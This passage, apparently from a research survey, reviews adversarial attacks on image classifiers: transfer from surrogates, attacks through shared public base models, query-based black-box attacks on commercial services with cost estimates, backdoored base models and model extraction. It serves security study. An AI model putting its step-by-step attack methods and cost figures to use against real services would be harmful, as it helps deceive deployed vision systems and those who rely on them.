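Katzir and Elovici argue that the literature exaggerates the danger because it reports average transfer rates, while an attacker needs to know whether one particular picture will work. In the studies they reviewed, 30% to 70% of examples transferred. They describe someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system undetected. Even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable, because failure means being caught. The same is true for spies who have spent months preparing an operation. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning (2025)* takes up the objection and calls for tests that consider attackers for whom failure has serious consequences.

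To show how hard it is to predict whether an example will transfer, Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker almost complete knowledge of the target. They trained a surrogate on MNIST's handwritten digits and built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 pictures. Then they trained 100 target networks with the same design, data and algorithm, changing only the random starting weights, and calculated the share of targets that each example fooled. This share was nearly the same for examples made from the same picture, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. So whether an example transfers depends mostly on the original picture and very little on which perturbation the attacker finds.

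This result does not fully support their conclusion that prediction is practically impossible. If transfer depends mostly on the picture, an attacker with the same knowledge could train a few dozen networks, see which pictures transfer to nearly all of them, and use only those. The experiment also used examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues note that examples the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence transfer better, so the test probably made transfer look less dependable than it can be. The objection is stronger for an attacker who knows nothing about the target's design or training.

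If success varies from picture to picture, the 2026 success rates may not hold for other pictures, because they were measured on only a few. The 90 identity pairs come from only ten photographs, so they are far from 90 independent trials. Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target images by hand and say that some attacks needed careful choices. In the identity test, however, they tried every pairing of the ten people, so they could not have dropped the pairs that failed. Altering a man's picture towards a woman's worked only 23% of the time on average, the lowest rate of any combination of sexes, but the groups were very small.

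None of the targeted success rates would be high enough for the traveller at the airport. Even the highest, 54.4% against Grok 4.2, means failing almost half the time. But many attackers can tolerate failures because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they can test pictures privately, through a paid interface or a private social-media account, and publish only one that works. If attempts were independent, three would give a 90% chance of at least one success against Grok 4.2, and ten would give 92% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Katzir and Elovici's data suggest that repeated attempts with one photograph would not be independent, so an attacker would do better to change the photograph than to recompute the perturbation. Someone who wants to spread a false story or sell a cheap watch usually has plenty of photographs to choose from.

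Their objection therefore holds for an attacker who has one chance, cannot test the picture beforehand and would face serious consequences for failing. It is much less relevant to attackers who can test their pictures on the same model their victims use.

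## Products built on a public base model

Many companies start from a public pretrained network, train it further on their own pictures and keep the result private. An attacker who downloads the public network, which is the product's base model, may have most of the product's weights. Attackers therefore often have a better surrogate than an unrelated model.

### Why developers leave most layers unchanged

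Fine-tuning begins with a copy of the base model. The developer replaces the last layer, which scores the base model's own categories, with a new one for the new task, such as telling fresh fruit from rotten. Training then adjusts the new layer and as many of the older layers as the developer chooses. The remaining layers are frozen, meaning their weights don't change. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, which are useful for almost any picture, so developers often have little reason to retrain them.

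A shortage of data is a stronger reason to build on a public model. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) built a model to recognise 65 people. They started from VGG-Face, a 16-layer public network trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 other people, and retrained only the last layer. With ten pictures of each person, the model was 93.47% accurate. The same design trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

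Retraining more layers can lower accuracy. With 90 pictures of each person, accuracy was 98.55% when only the last layer was retrained and 75.85% when every layer was. With 50 pictures of each person, retraining two more layers cut accuracy from 97.69% to 19.1%. A small developer is therefore usually right to leave most of the base model unchanged.

A product built on a public base model can itself be almost entirely public. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) fine-tuned MobileNetV2 by following TensorFlow's official tutorial. The software counts 156 layers in the network, and 154 of them kept their public weights unchanged.

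### Why matching one frozen layer is enough

Let T(x) be the list of numbers that the last frozen layer produces for a picture x. The layers above it, which the developer trained privately, turn that list into an answer. If h stands for those private layers, the whole product computes

S(x) = h(T(x))

The attacker knows the public lower layers T but not the private layers h, and so has white-box access to the lower layers and grey-box access to the product S. Suppose the attacker alters a picture x into x′ so that T(x′) = T(t), where t is a picture of something else. Then h receives the same input for x′ as for t, so S(x′) = S(t), whatever the private layers do.

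An exact match is rarely possible with a small perturbation, so Wang and colleagues looked for the altered picture that minimises

‖T(x′) − T(t)‖

while keeping the visible change within a budget. A near match is usually enough. Suppose the frozen part produces three numbers, (0, 3, 2) for the attacker's photograph and (4, 0, 1) for the target's, and the private layer scores the target's name by subtracting the second number from the first. The attacker's photograph scores −3 and the target's scores 4. If the altered photograph reaches (3.6, 0.3, 1.1), it scores 3.3. The attacker doesn't need to know the scoring rule, because most rules give similar scores to similar inputs.

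Attacking the base model's final output instead works poorly. Wang and colleagues made ordinary white-box adversarial examples on the base models, and fewer than 0.3% fooled the fine-tuned versions in each of the four tasks tested. The examples crossed boundaries between the base model's original categories, but fine-tuning had replaced the layer that set those boundaries.

### Teachers and students

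Wang and colleagues were the first to systematically study this inheritance. They called the public network the teacher and the fine-tuned one the student. For each of four tasks, they chose the fine-tuning method that gave the most accurate student, then attacked that student using the teacher, a picture of the target and knowledge of which layers were frozen. They measured targeted success on 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures. They limited visible distortion rather than the change to each pixel, and set the limit at levels where they could not see the changes themselves.

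| Student's task | Teacher | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG-16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG-16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet-50 | none | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Success falls as developers retrain more layers, but the rows also differ in task, teacher and distortion budget, so comparisons within a single student are better evidence. On the traffic-sign model, the attack worked best when it matched the tenth layer, the last frozen one. Later layers no longer had the teacher's weights, and earlier layers represent lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. On the face model, targeted success fell to 1.2% or less when the attack matched layer 10 or an earlier one.

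The untargeted figure for irises means little because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that nearly every altered picture fooled it, whichever layer the attack matched.

These results assume that the attacker knows the teacher, but Wang and colleagues also showed how to identify it from the student. For each candidate teacher, they made pictures that drove the numbers entering the last layer close to zero. The scores of a student built on that teacher then depended almost entirely on its last layer's fixed offsets, so they were nearly equal across all categories. Students of other teachers gave uneven scores. On a scale from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1 (completely unequal), the averages for seven students were at most 0.058 with the right teacher's pictures and at least 0.443 with any other's. The method even distinguished two releases of Inception v3 with the same design but different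 weights.

The method failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers would have retrained more than the last layer. It requires a score for every category rather than a single label, and the right teacher must be among the candidates, though in 2018 there were only a few good public ones to try.

The researchers also built student models from Google's, Microsoft's and PyTorch's fine-tuning tutorials. When all but the last layer stayed frozen, the attack succeeded 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. Freezing those layers was the default in Google's tutorial but not in Microsoft's. The team attacked only its own models, so the rates measure how often the attack worked on models built from the tutorials in 2018, not how many of the companies' customers had vulnerable products.

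### What was inside Android apps

Researchers could examine real products through phone apps, because an app that recognises pictures offline has to include its model. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps and found 267 models in TensorFlow's format for phones across 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were identical copies from one Google toolkit. They compared the other 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model library, and identified 43 as fine-tuned from them. Of those 43, 21 were image classifiers based on MobileNet V1 or V2, and nine were object detectors based on MobileNet V1.

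The 43 models were counted because their structure is similar to that of a public model. This does not prove that they still contain public weights, because a developer could copy a published design and train it from scratch. Six of the 43 shared more than 95% of their weights with a public model.

Huang and colleagues then attacked ten of the apps' models, all based on MobileNet, with 11 methods. For each model, they compared adversarial examples made on the matching base model with examples made on a randomly chosen public network. Knowing the base model raised the average success rate from 7% to 23%. Examples made on the matching base fooled all ten models at least once, while those made on random networks fooled only four. The study used only ten pictures per app, so a single picture changed a method's success rate on an app by ten percentage points.

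Attacks also succeeded more often against models that shared more of their weights with their base, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models. Without the two closest copies, the correlation is still about 0.84. But those two were also the easiest to fool with a random public network, which suggests that they were fragile for other reasons. The correlation between similarity and the gain from knowing the base model, rather than total success, is lower, at about 0.76. The relationship is plausible, but ten models are too few to establish how strong it is.

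In their 2022 follow-up, Huang and Chen strengthened the attack by fine-tuning their own surrogate. They took the same base model as the app's developer, retrained roughly the same layers, and taught it to distinguish one of the app's categories from another. The surrogate therefore shared the app's starting weights and part of its task. They fooled 38 of the 53 apps with fine-tuned models. Most of the failures they explain had practical causes. Some apps lacked the file listing their categories, and for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer there were too few pictures to train a surrogate. MobileNet V1 and V2 were again the most common base models, accounting for 24 of the 56 fine-tuned models in those apps.

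The count of 38 does not measure how often each app failed. In three apps that Huang and Chen describe in detail, the attack fooled a skin-cancer detector on 47 of 50 pictures, a traffic-sign reader on 38 of 50 and a banknote reader for blind people on 28 of 50. In one case, the skin-cancer app labelled a melanoma as healthy skin.

Attacks on apps are easier to prepare than attacks on hosted services. Although the phone format did not allow the researchers to compute gradients directly, they could open the model file, compare its weights with public ones and run it as often as they liked. An attacker can do none of this with a hosted service, so the app results do not carry over to hosted services.

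### Attacks that need only the base model

Both earlier approaches required some knowledge of the product's task, either a picture of the target or examples of its categories. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) examined what an attacker could do with only the base model, which they call the backbone. They fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public backbones, using four sets of pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. They retrained every layer in some models and only the new layers in others. Using each model in turn as a target gave about 20,000 comparisons between attackers' surrogates and targets.

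Their backbone attack uses PGD to maximise

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

where B(x) is the backbone's embedding of the original picture and B(x′) that of the altered one. It pushes the embedding away from where it started, in whatever direction is easiest, so it needs no target picture and cannot choose the wrong answer. The attack begins from a slightly randomised picture for a mathematical reason. At the original picture the cosine is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction.

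On average, this attack transferred better than attacks from nearly all the surrogates fine-tuned without full knowledge of the target, and it came close to a white-box attack on the target itself. For an attacker using a fine-tuned surrogate, not knowing whether the developer had retrained the whole model hurt transfer the most. Not knowing the training images mattered less, and not knowing how many new layers the developer had added hardly mattered.

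The backbone attack also did much better than a black-box attack, but the black-box method was limited to ten queries per picture, and Arakelyan and colleagues say that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The backbone attack has the advantage of requiring no queries, but the experiment does not show that it beats a black-box attack allowed thousands of queries.

Average success rates ranged from 48% to 90% across backbones on CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 50% on flowers. These rates count every wrong answer, including those that would have been wrong without an attack, so weak models look more vulnerable than they are.

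In a further test, the backbone attack did at least as well on average as attacks using surrogates trained with the target's exact recipe except for batch size. The researchers conclude that having the backbone's weights is as useful as knowing everything about the target except its weights. But those surrogates also started from the public backbone. The test therefore shows that the recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the backbone, but it doesn't measure how much the recipe would help without it.

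An attack on an encoder's output, called the embedding, can affect several products at once. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of final layers on a frozen copy of DINOv2, a public image encoder from Meta. One set named the objects in a picture and the other marked their outlines. They then altered each picture to disrupt the encoder's output, without using either set of final layers. The root-mean-square change was about 2.5 levels out of 255. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the score for outlines fell from 81.4 to 11.6.

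By comparison, a perturbation designed to spoil the outlines left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Attacking the shared encoder was almost as effective on each task as an attack designed for that task, and it did far more damage across the two tasks combined.

The same approach lowered DINOv2's image-search score from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easiest set of searches. It also worked on PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, even though the attack used only the image encoder and not the much larger language model. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions whose answers were not a number, yes or no. PaliGemma captioned a photograph of three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant as "A cat is eating a dead mouse on a table."

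Pulfer and colleagues say that resizing or flipping the pictures weakens their attack, which limits its use against products that do either. They also did not choose which wrong answers the products gave. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) takes up that harder problem, counting an attack on an unknown product as successful only if the product gives the answer the attacker predicted.

### What counts as the same model

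A fully retrained product starts from a public model but may share no exact weight with it. The evidence in the table on whether such a product remains vulnerable looks contradictory. The DINOv2 figures count all wrong answers under attack, while the others count only those on pictures that the product had labelled correctly before the attack.

| Study and task | Fooled, base model frozen | Fooled, every layer retrained |
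|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ants and bees | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Chin and colleagues, dog breeds | 96.1% | 89.4% |
| Chin and colleagues, birds | 96.5% | 50.3% |
| Chin and colleagues, flowers | 86.4% | 14.1% |
| Pulfer and colleagues, DINOv2 | 99.8% | 7.6% |

The results make more sense if an attack's success depends on how far the weights moved from the base model, rather than on whether the developer allowed them to move. Wang and colleagues trained the ant and bee model for only 25 passes through the pictures, in very small steps, so it probably stayed close to its base model. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) measured the distance directly. Across five tasks and several ways of fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often as a model's weights and internal features moved further from those of the base model.

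Chin and colleagues allowed a perturbation of up to 102 levels out of 255, compared with 8 for Pulfer and colleagues, which may account for part of the difference between the two studies. But noise alone does not explain the high rates, because the same pictures fooled models of the same design trained from random weights only 3% to 7% of the time.

An attacker can also retrain a surrogate to imitate the product. In Huang and Chen's tests on flowers, their surrogates fooled a MobileNetV2 product 36% of the time when the base was frozen and 50% to 58% of the time when the developer had retrained between 10 and 60 of its layers. The skin-cancer app that failed on 47 of 50 pictures had a fully retrained base. Examples of the task seem to help attackers in other fields too. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, used a public encoder and a few labelled recordings to attack private models that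 interpret electrical recordings of the brain. Their adversarial examples transferred to both frozen and fully retrained models, and did better than attacks that ignored the task. Full retraining therefore reduces the risk from a simple attack on the base model, often greatly, but protects less against an attacker who can imitate the product's training.

Developers also change a model's weights when they compress it to make it smaller, often by storing each weight as one of 256 values instead of as a precise decimal number. Almost every weight changes slightly, so a strict comparison would find nothing in common with the original, yet the two models behave nearly alike. Three of the ten app models that Huang and colleagues attacked have file names indicating this 8-bit storage. Attacks using the right base model had average success rates of 12%, 26% and 28% on these three, compared with 0%,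 0% and 2% using random public networks. The average for the three, 22%, is about the same as for the other seven. These results don't suggest that compression protects a model, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after compression.

Two models can also share weaknesses without sharing an ancestor. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 deepfake detectors, varying the network design, the pretraining and the fake pictures used for training. They measured the effect of sharing each factor by comparing pairs that were otherwise alike. With one attack method, training two detectors on the same fakes raised transfer by 19 percentage points, and sharing the kind of pretraining raised it by 21. With another method, sharing the exact network design had the largest effect, at 22 points.

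These effects are substantial, since average transfer was only 7% with one method and 20% with the other. A company that trains its own network on a popular public dataset may therefore share weaknesses with public models even if it doesn't use their weights. An attacker who knows the base model can download it and measure the connection, instead of hoping that separate training led to similar results.

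### Is wide reuse a separate risk?

Public base models are usually widely used, but a model can be one without the other. If only one product uses a public model, an attacker has one target. When a supplier licenses a secret model to a thousand companies, attackers can't download it, but anyone who obtained it could attack all thousand. Wang and colleagues point out that keeping a base model private might not prevent this, because an attacker could pose as a customer.

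An attacker could prepare one set of inputs and try it on every product built on the same frozen base model. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, made inputs that caused one value in VGG-Face's last frozen layer to become very large and kept the rest near zero. Such an input often makes a fine-tuned model identify it as some person with high confidence. It starts from a blank image and doesn't need to look like a face, so it would not deceive a human guard.

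Reuse also makes products fail together. Suppose ten products each misread 20% of an attacker's pictures. If their failures were independent, all ten would misread the same picture about once in ten million attempts. If a shared base made them all fail on the same pictures, all ten would misread 20% of them. Real products would fall between these extremes, but a second product built on the same base would be a much weaker check on the first than one would expect from its separate brand name. Cong and colleagues therefore call a vulnerable public encoder a shared upstream risk rather than a weakness of one model.

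Many apparently separate apps can depend on one developer's work. In the 2022 collection of app models, 1,120 of 1,345, or 83%, were unchanged parts of the same Google toolkit. This figure counts files, not attacks, and includes tools for reading barcodes and text as well as detecting faces.

Wide reuse of a public base model can do harm even if attackers never read its weights. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attacker publishes a base model with a hidden fault. The fault later appears in products whose developers fine-tuned the model on harmless data. The danger arises because developers trust the same download, so keeping the weights secret from outsiders would not remove it if the supplier were the attacker.

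Reuse also means that one improvement to a base model can protect many products. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to make an encoder robust once for use in many tasks. Existing products would not benefit until their developers replaced their copies of the old weights and fine-tuned again.

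## What answers from a hosted service add

Transfer attacks and attacks through a shared base model require no contact with the product until it receives the finished picture. If the product is a hosted service, the attacker can usually pay to query it first. The answers can help the attacker test a finished example, guide the search for one, and train a copy of the model.

Testing requires the least from the service, only one query per picture and a single label in return. To guide a search, the attacker submits many versions of the same picture and needs answers detailed enough to show which versions come closer to success. Training a copy takes answers about hundreds or thousands of different pictures. Once the copy is good enough, the attacker can use it as a surrogate and compute its gradients without querying the service again.

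### What the attacker can ask and what comes back

Suya and colleagues classify black-box attacks by what the attacks assume about the attacker, including whether the attacker can query the target before the real attempt and use each answer to choose the next query. A criminal writing malware to get past a stranger's virus scanner may not be able to do this, but someone who buys a device containing an encrypted model may be able to query that model without limit.

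Services also differ in whether they return only the top label, scores for the few best labels, or a score for every label. Commercial services most often return scores for a few labels. Google's labelling service, for instance, draws on tens of thousands of possible labels, and ordinary customers have no use for a score for each.

The classification also covers how much data the attacker has and how closely it matches the target's training data. But an attacker can benefit from pictures they don't have by downloading a network trained on pictures similar to the target's. Suya and colleagues therefore record the availability of pretrained models separately, and rate each model by the data it was trained on.

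The amount of detail in a service's answers makes a large difference. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attacks succeed almost every time when the service returns all the scores and about 20% of the time when it returns only the label. Most commercial services return only a few scores. Their survey found only one published attack designed for that case, and when they built a better one, a label-only attack still beat it in most of their comparison, although a few scores should give an attacker some advantage over none. They take this as evidence that the field has neglected the case, not that a few scores are worthless. Results for attackers who see every score are based on more information than most commercial services provide.

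### Finding a direction from scores

Estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time takes hundreds of thousands of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the pixel values at once in random patterns and recorded whether the score rose or fell. Their estimate of the gradient is the average, over n random patterns u, of

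[P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] / 2σ × u

where x is the current picture, P is the score of the label that the attacker wants, and σ is a small step. Each pattern counts in proportion to how steeply the score rises along it.

Suppose a service gives a score of 0.20 for "cat" to a picture with only two pixel values, both 0.50. The attacker wants to raise that score and sets σ to 0.01. The first random pattern is (1, 1). The picture (0.51, 0.51) scores 0.22 and (0.49, 0.49) scores 0.18, so the score rises by 0.04 over a step of 0.02, a slope of 2. This pattern contributes 2 × (1, 1), or (2, 2). The next pattern is (1, −2). The picture (0.51, 0.48) scores 0.25 and (0.49, 0.52) scores 0.15, a slope of 5, so this pattern contributes (5, −10). The average of the two contributions is (3.5, −4).

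The true gradient in this example is (3, −1). The estimate is rough, but both signs are right, and PGD uses only the signs. Raising the first value by 0.05 and lowering the second by 0.05 increases the score from 0.20 to 0.40.

The method saves queries on real pictures, though not with only two pixel values, where measuring each value separately also takes four queries. Against Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues based each estimate on only 50 altered pictures. Each estimate is very poor. With so many pixel values, 25 opposite pairs of random patterns give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.01. But the errors in successive estimates mostly cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 231 estimates together would have a cosine of about 0.15.

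That number of estimates takes 11,550 queries, the median in their main test. They tried to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label, with a budget of 0.05, and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures. When they could see only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. For this version they started from a photograph of the target category, so that the label they wanted was in the answer from the beginning. They then changed the photograph step by step towards the picture people were supposed to see, keeping the label in the answer.

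With only the top label, the researchers needed a median of 2.7 million queries and succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures. They had no score, so they made one by adding slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often the label stayed the same, which meant that each measurement took 50 queries instead of one.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, Google's commercial labelling service. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but was labelled "dog" by the service, with a score of 91%. They allowed a budget of 0.1, twice the one in their other tests. They give no query count for this single picture. The result showed that an outsider could make a commercial service give a chosen wrong answer, but the query counts of 11,550, 49,624 and 2.7 million all come from attacks on a public network that the researchers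 ran themselves.

An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient. In random search, the attacker makes a random change, checks the new score, and keeps the change if it helps. In the two-pixel example, increasing both values by 0.05 would raise the "cat" score to 0.30, and then lowering the second value to 0.45 would raise it to 0.40. The best-known method of this kind, the Square Attack, changes square patches of the picture. In a test by Suya and colleagues, it always succeeded and took 2,317 queries on average. They found that such methods tend to do better than gradient estimation when the budget limits the change to each pixel.

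### Following the boundary when there are only labels

A label usually stays the same when a picture changes slightly, so a single answer near the original says very little. Most label-only attacks measure distance instead. The attacker chooses a direction v and looks for

g(v) = the smallest r at which the label of x + r·v is wrong

To find r, the attacker moves far enough along v for the label to change, then repeatedly queries the midpoint of the range that contains the change. Eight queries narrow a range of 0.5 to about 0.002. The attacker then alters the direction and keeps the new one if the distance is shorter. The attack succeeds once the distance is within the perturbation budget.

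Suppose the service in the two-pixel example hides its scores and returns "cat" only when the score is above 0.5. The label changes when the attacker raises both values by 0.15, or when the attacker raises the first and lowers the second by only 0.075 each. The attacker can tell from the smaller change that the second value should go down, without seeing a score.

Testing the sign of each value separately would take far too long for a picture with 150,528 values. An earlier method, RayS, flips the signs of large blocks together, then of progressively smaller ones. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved both the starting direction and the blocks. They derive the starting direction from the picture's mix of coarse and fine patterns, which requires no queries. They then group neighbouring values that have the same sign,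 which reduces about 150,000 separate choices to between 6,000 and 20,000. They also save queries by comparing pairs of directions instead of measuring each distance precisely, an idea taken from the ADBA method.

The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures for which each method made a ResNet-50 network give any wrong label, by changing pixel values by up to about 13 levels out of 255.

| Queries allowed per picture | RayS | ADBA | 2026 method |
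|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

Almost all of the improvement comes at small query limits, which matter most to someone attacking a commercial service. A large CLIP model was harder to fool. Against it, the new method succeeded on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000.

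Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They report needing 10 to 20 queries per picture, where ADBA needed tens or hundreds. These were untargeted attacks, so the figures are not comparable with the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed to force a chosen label. For that harder task, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives a usual range of 10,000 to 50,000 queries when only labels are available, which implies a reduction of at least fifty times since 2018, though on different networks.

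### Letting public models propose the changes

All the methods so far start with little or no knowledge of where the target is weak. Public networks can provide some of that knowledge. In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses them as surrogates to find changes that are likely to work, and uses the service's answers only to choose among those changes or to complete the attack.

Suya and colleagues built adversarial examples on four surrogates, tested them on the target, and ran the Square Attack only on the pictures that had failed. The average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, and the attack still succeeded on every picture. Such an average can combine two very different groups of pictures. If 95 out of 100 worked on the first attempt and the other five took 2,317 queries each, the average would be about 117.

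*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports a label-only attack on ResNet-50 that started from a perturbation made on a public CLIP model. This starting point cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the pictures needed no more than 12 queries, while a minority took thousands.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, went further and let the answers adjust the surrogates' influence. They downloaded 20 public ImageNet networks and used PGD to minimise

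w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₂₀L₂₀

where L₁ is the first network's loss for the attacker's chosen label, w₁ is the weight given to that network, and the 20 weights add up to 1. The first picture gives every network equal weight. If it fails, the attacker makes two more, one with a slightly higher weight for a particular network and one with a slightly lower weight, and keeps whichever brings the target closer to the wrong answer. The attacker then moves on to another network. The queries therefore have to settle only 20 numbers, rather than 150,528 pixel values.

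In laboratory tests with a budget of 16 levels, this attack forced the chosen label on 96% of pictures for VGG-19, using an average of 3.0 queries. For DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, it succeeded on more than 99%, with an average of 1.8. For VGG-19, 54% had already succeeded at the first query, so the answers added about 42 percentage points to transfer alone. These targets were favourable, however, because the 20 surrogates included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt.

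Cai and colleagues also ran a test that used no scores. They prepared a sequence of pictures using VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target, then submitted them to other networks until one of the pictures worked. This fooled MobileNetV2 on nearly all of 100 pictures, but ViT-L-16, a large transformer, on only 63%. The sequence still helped, since the first picture alone had fooled the transformer 18% of the time.

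The researchers then attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose model and training data they did not know. They took 100 pictures that the service labelled correctly and allowed changes of up to 12 levels out of 255. The attack changed the top label for 91 of them, after an average of 2.9 queries. An earlier hybrid method, TREMBA, needed about eight queries in a similar experiment. Generating each picture from the 20 surrogates took 18 seconds on one graphics card, so a typical attack took less than a minute of computing.

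More recent work has found the same pattern on other services. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which combines surrogates with a limited number of queries, displaced the top three categories returned by Baidu's object-recognition service for 46 of 50 pictures. Many were already misclassified before the querying stage finished. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 for a transfer attack built on three public CLIP encoders. When transfer works that well, attackers may need the service's answers mainly to test the result rather than to guide the attack.

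### What the queries cost

In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed labelling as free for the first 1,000 pictures each month and $1.50 per 1,000 after that, up to five million. The table applies the paid rate to every attack, including those that researchers ran on a public network.

| Attack | What counted as success | Queries per picture | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
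| Google's service, 20 surrogates (2022) | any change of top label | 2.9 on average | $0.004 |
| Four commercial services, labels only (2026) | any wrong label | 10 to 20 | $0.02 to $0.03 |
| Inception v3, all scores (2018) | chosen label | median 11,550 | $17 |
| Inception v3, top label and its score (2018) | chosen label | median 49,624 | $74 |
| Inception v3, top label only (2018) | chosen label | median 2.7 million | $4,050 |

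The whole Google experiment by Cai and colleagues took 290 queries, which would fit within one month's free allowance. Google Cloud's *Vision AI* page offers new customers up to $300 in credit, enough for 200,000 labelling queries, or about 17 attacks of the kind that took 11,550 queries. Cost is therefore no real obstacle to any of these attacks, except perhaps the last.

Published query counts may make the attacker's work look easier than it is, because researchers face few of the restrictions that a service could impose. Rate limits, however, matter less than one might expect. Google Cloud lists a default limit of 1,800 labelling requests a minute for each customer project. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six and a half minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours.

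Checks on customers could matter more than price. Google's default limit for recognising celebrities is zero, so a customer has to ask for access before sending any pictures. Ordinary labelling has no such default, but the operator may still notice a long series of near-identical queries. A hybrid attack's greatest advantage is that its three queries look much more like ordinary use than 11,550 do. It also reduces the cost from $17 to less than a cent, but that saving hardly matters to most attackers.

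A better reason to doubt the published query counts is that they usually leave out failed attempts. Liu and colleagues (2026) follow this common practice and average only over successful attacks. With a limit of 50 queries per picture, their method succeeded on 55% of pictures, using 23 queries on average. It failed on the other 45% after using all 50. When those queries are included, each success took about 64 queries, nearly three times the reported average.

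The figure of 2.9 for Google's service probably has the same problem. In the laboratory, Cai and colleagues gave up on a picture after 50 queries. If the nine failures on Google's service had each used 50, they alone would have added 4.5 to the average, so the researchers must either have left the failures out or stopped sooner. Counting 50 queries for each failure, the attack would need about eight queries per success, which is still very cheap. The failures therefore do not change the conclusion about money, but an operator would see more attempts than the average suggests.

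The definition of success weakens the result considerably more. Google's service usually returns about ten labels, and Cai and colleagues counted any change in the first one as a success. When Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of skiers, the service scored "dog" at 91% and "dog-like mammal" at 87%. If a real photograph of a dog got those scores, lowering "dog" by five points would count as a successful attack, though the service would still have recognised the animal. When Mao and colleagues required every acceptable label to disappear, transfer attacks on Google's service succeeded only 23.2% of the time on average. Part of that difference comes from their much weaker attacks, but Cai and colleagues' 91% success rate still does not measure the share of pictures that the service failed to recognise.

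Published success rates also depend on choosing targets with no special defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested the attack by Cai and colleagues on two versions of ResNet-50, using ten surrogates and a perturbation budget of 4 levels out of 255. The attack fooled the ordinary version on 81% of pictures and an adversarially trained version on about 3%. Allowing four times as many queries did not close the gap. Of the 13 attacks they tried on the adversarially trained version, the most successful was the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates and fooled the model on only 16% of pictures.

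An attacker can recover part of the loss by using downloaded adversarially trained networks as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found that this raised the hybrid attack's success rate from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the most resistant public models. Outsiders do not know whether Google, Baidu and the others train their models this way. The high success rates of attacks on their services suggest that, at the time of the tests, they either did not or had not done so effectively.

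### Training a copy

In model extraction, or model stealing, an outsider uses a service's answers to train a model that does the same job, without obtaining the service's weights. In February 2020, Yu, Yang and colleagues reported in *CloudLeak* that they had extracted models from services run by Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai. They used "stealing" to mean training a substitute whose accuracy on a set of test pictures was close to the service's.

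They started from a public network, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-50, and kept most of its layers frozen. They then sent pictures to the service and trained the remaining layers to give the same answers. To learn more from each query, they chose pictures the current substitute was least certain about and altered them to be close to its decision boundary. The service's answers to such pictures show where its boundaries between categories lie, whereas its answers to easy pictures only confirm what the substitute already does. They repeated the process as the substitute improved.

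| Service and task | Accuracy of the service | Accuracy of the substitute | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 77.9% | 76.1% | 2,150 | $2.15 |
| Microsoft, flowers | 90.7% | 88.1% | 2,550 | $7.65 |
| Google, flowers | 89.2% | 88.1% | 2,550 | not given |
| IBM, faces of 83 people | 84.9% | 83.7% | 3,320 | not given |
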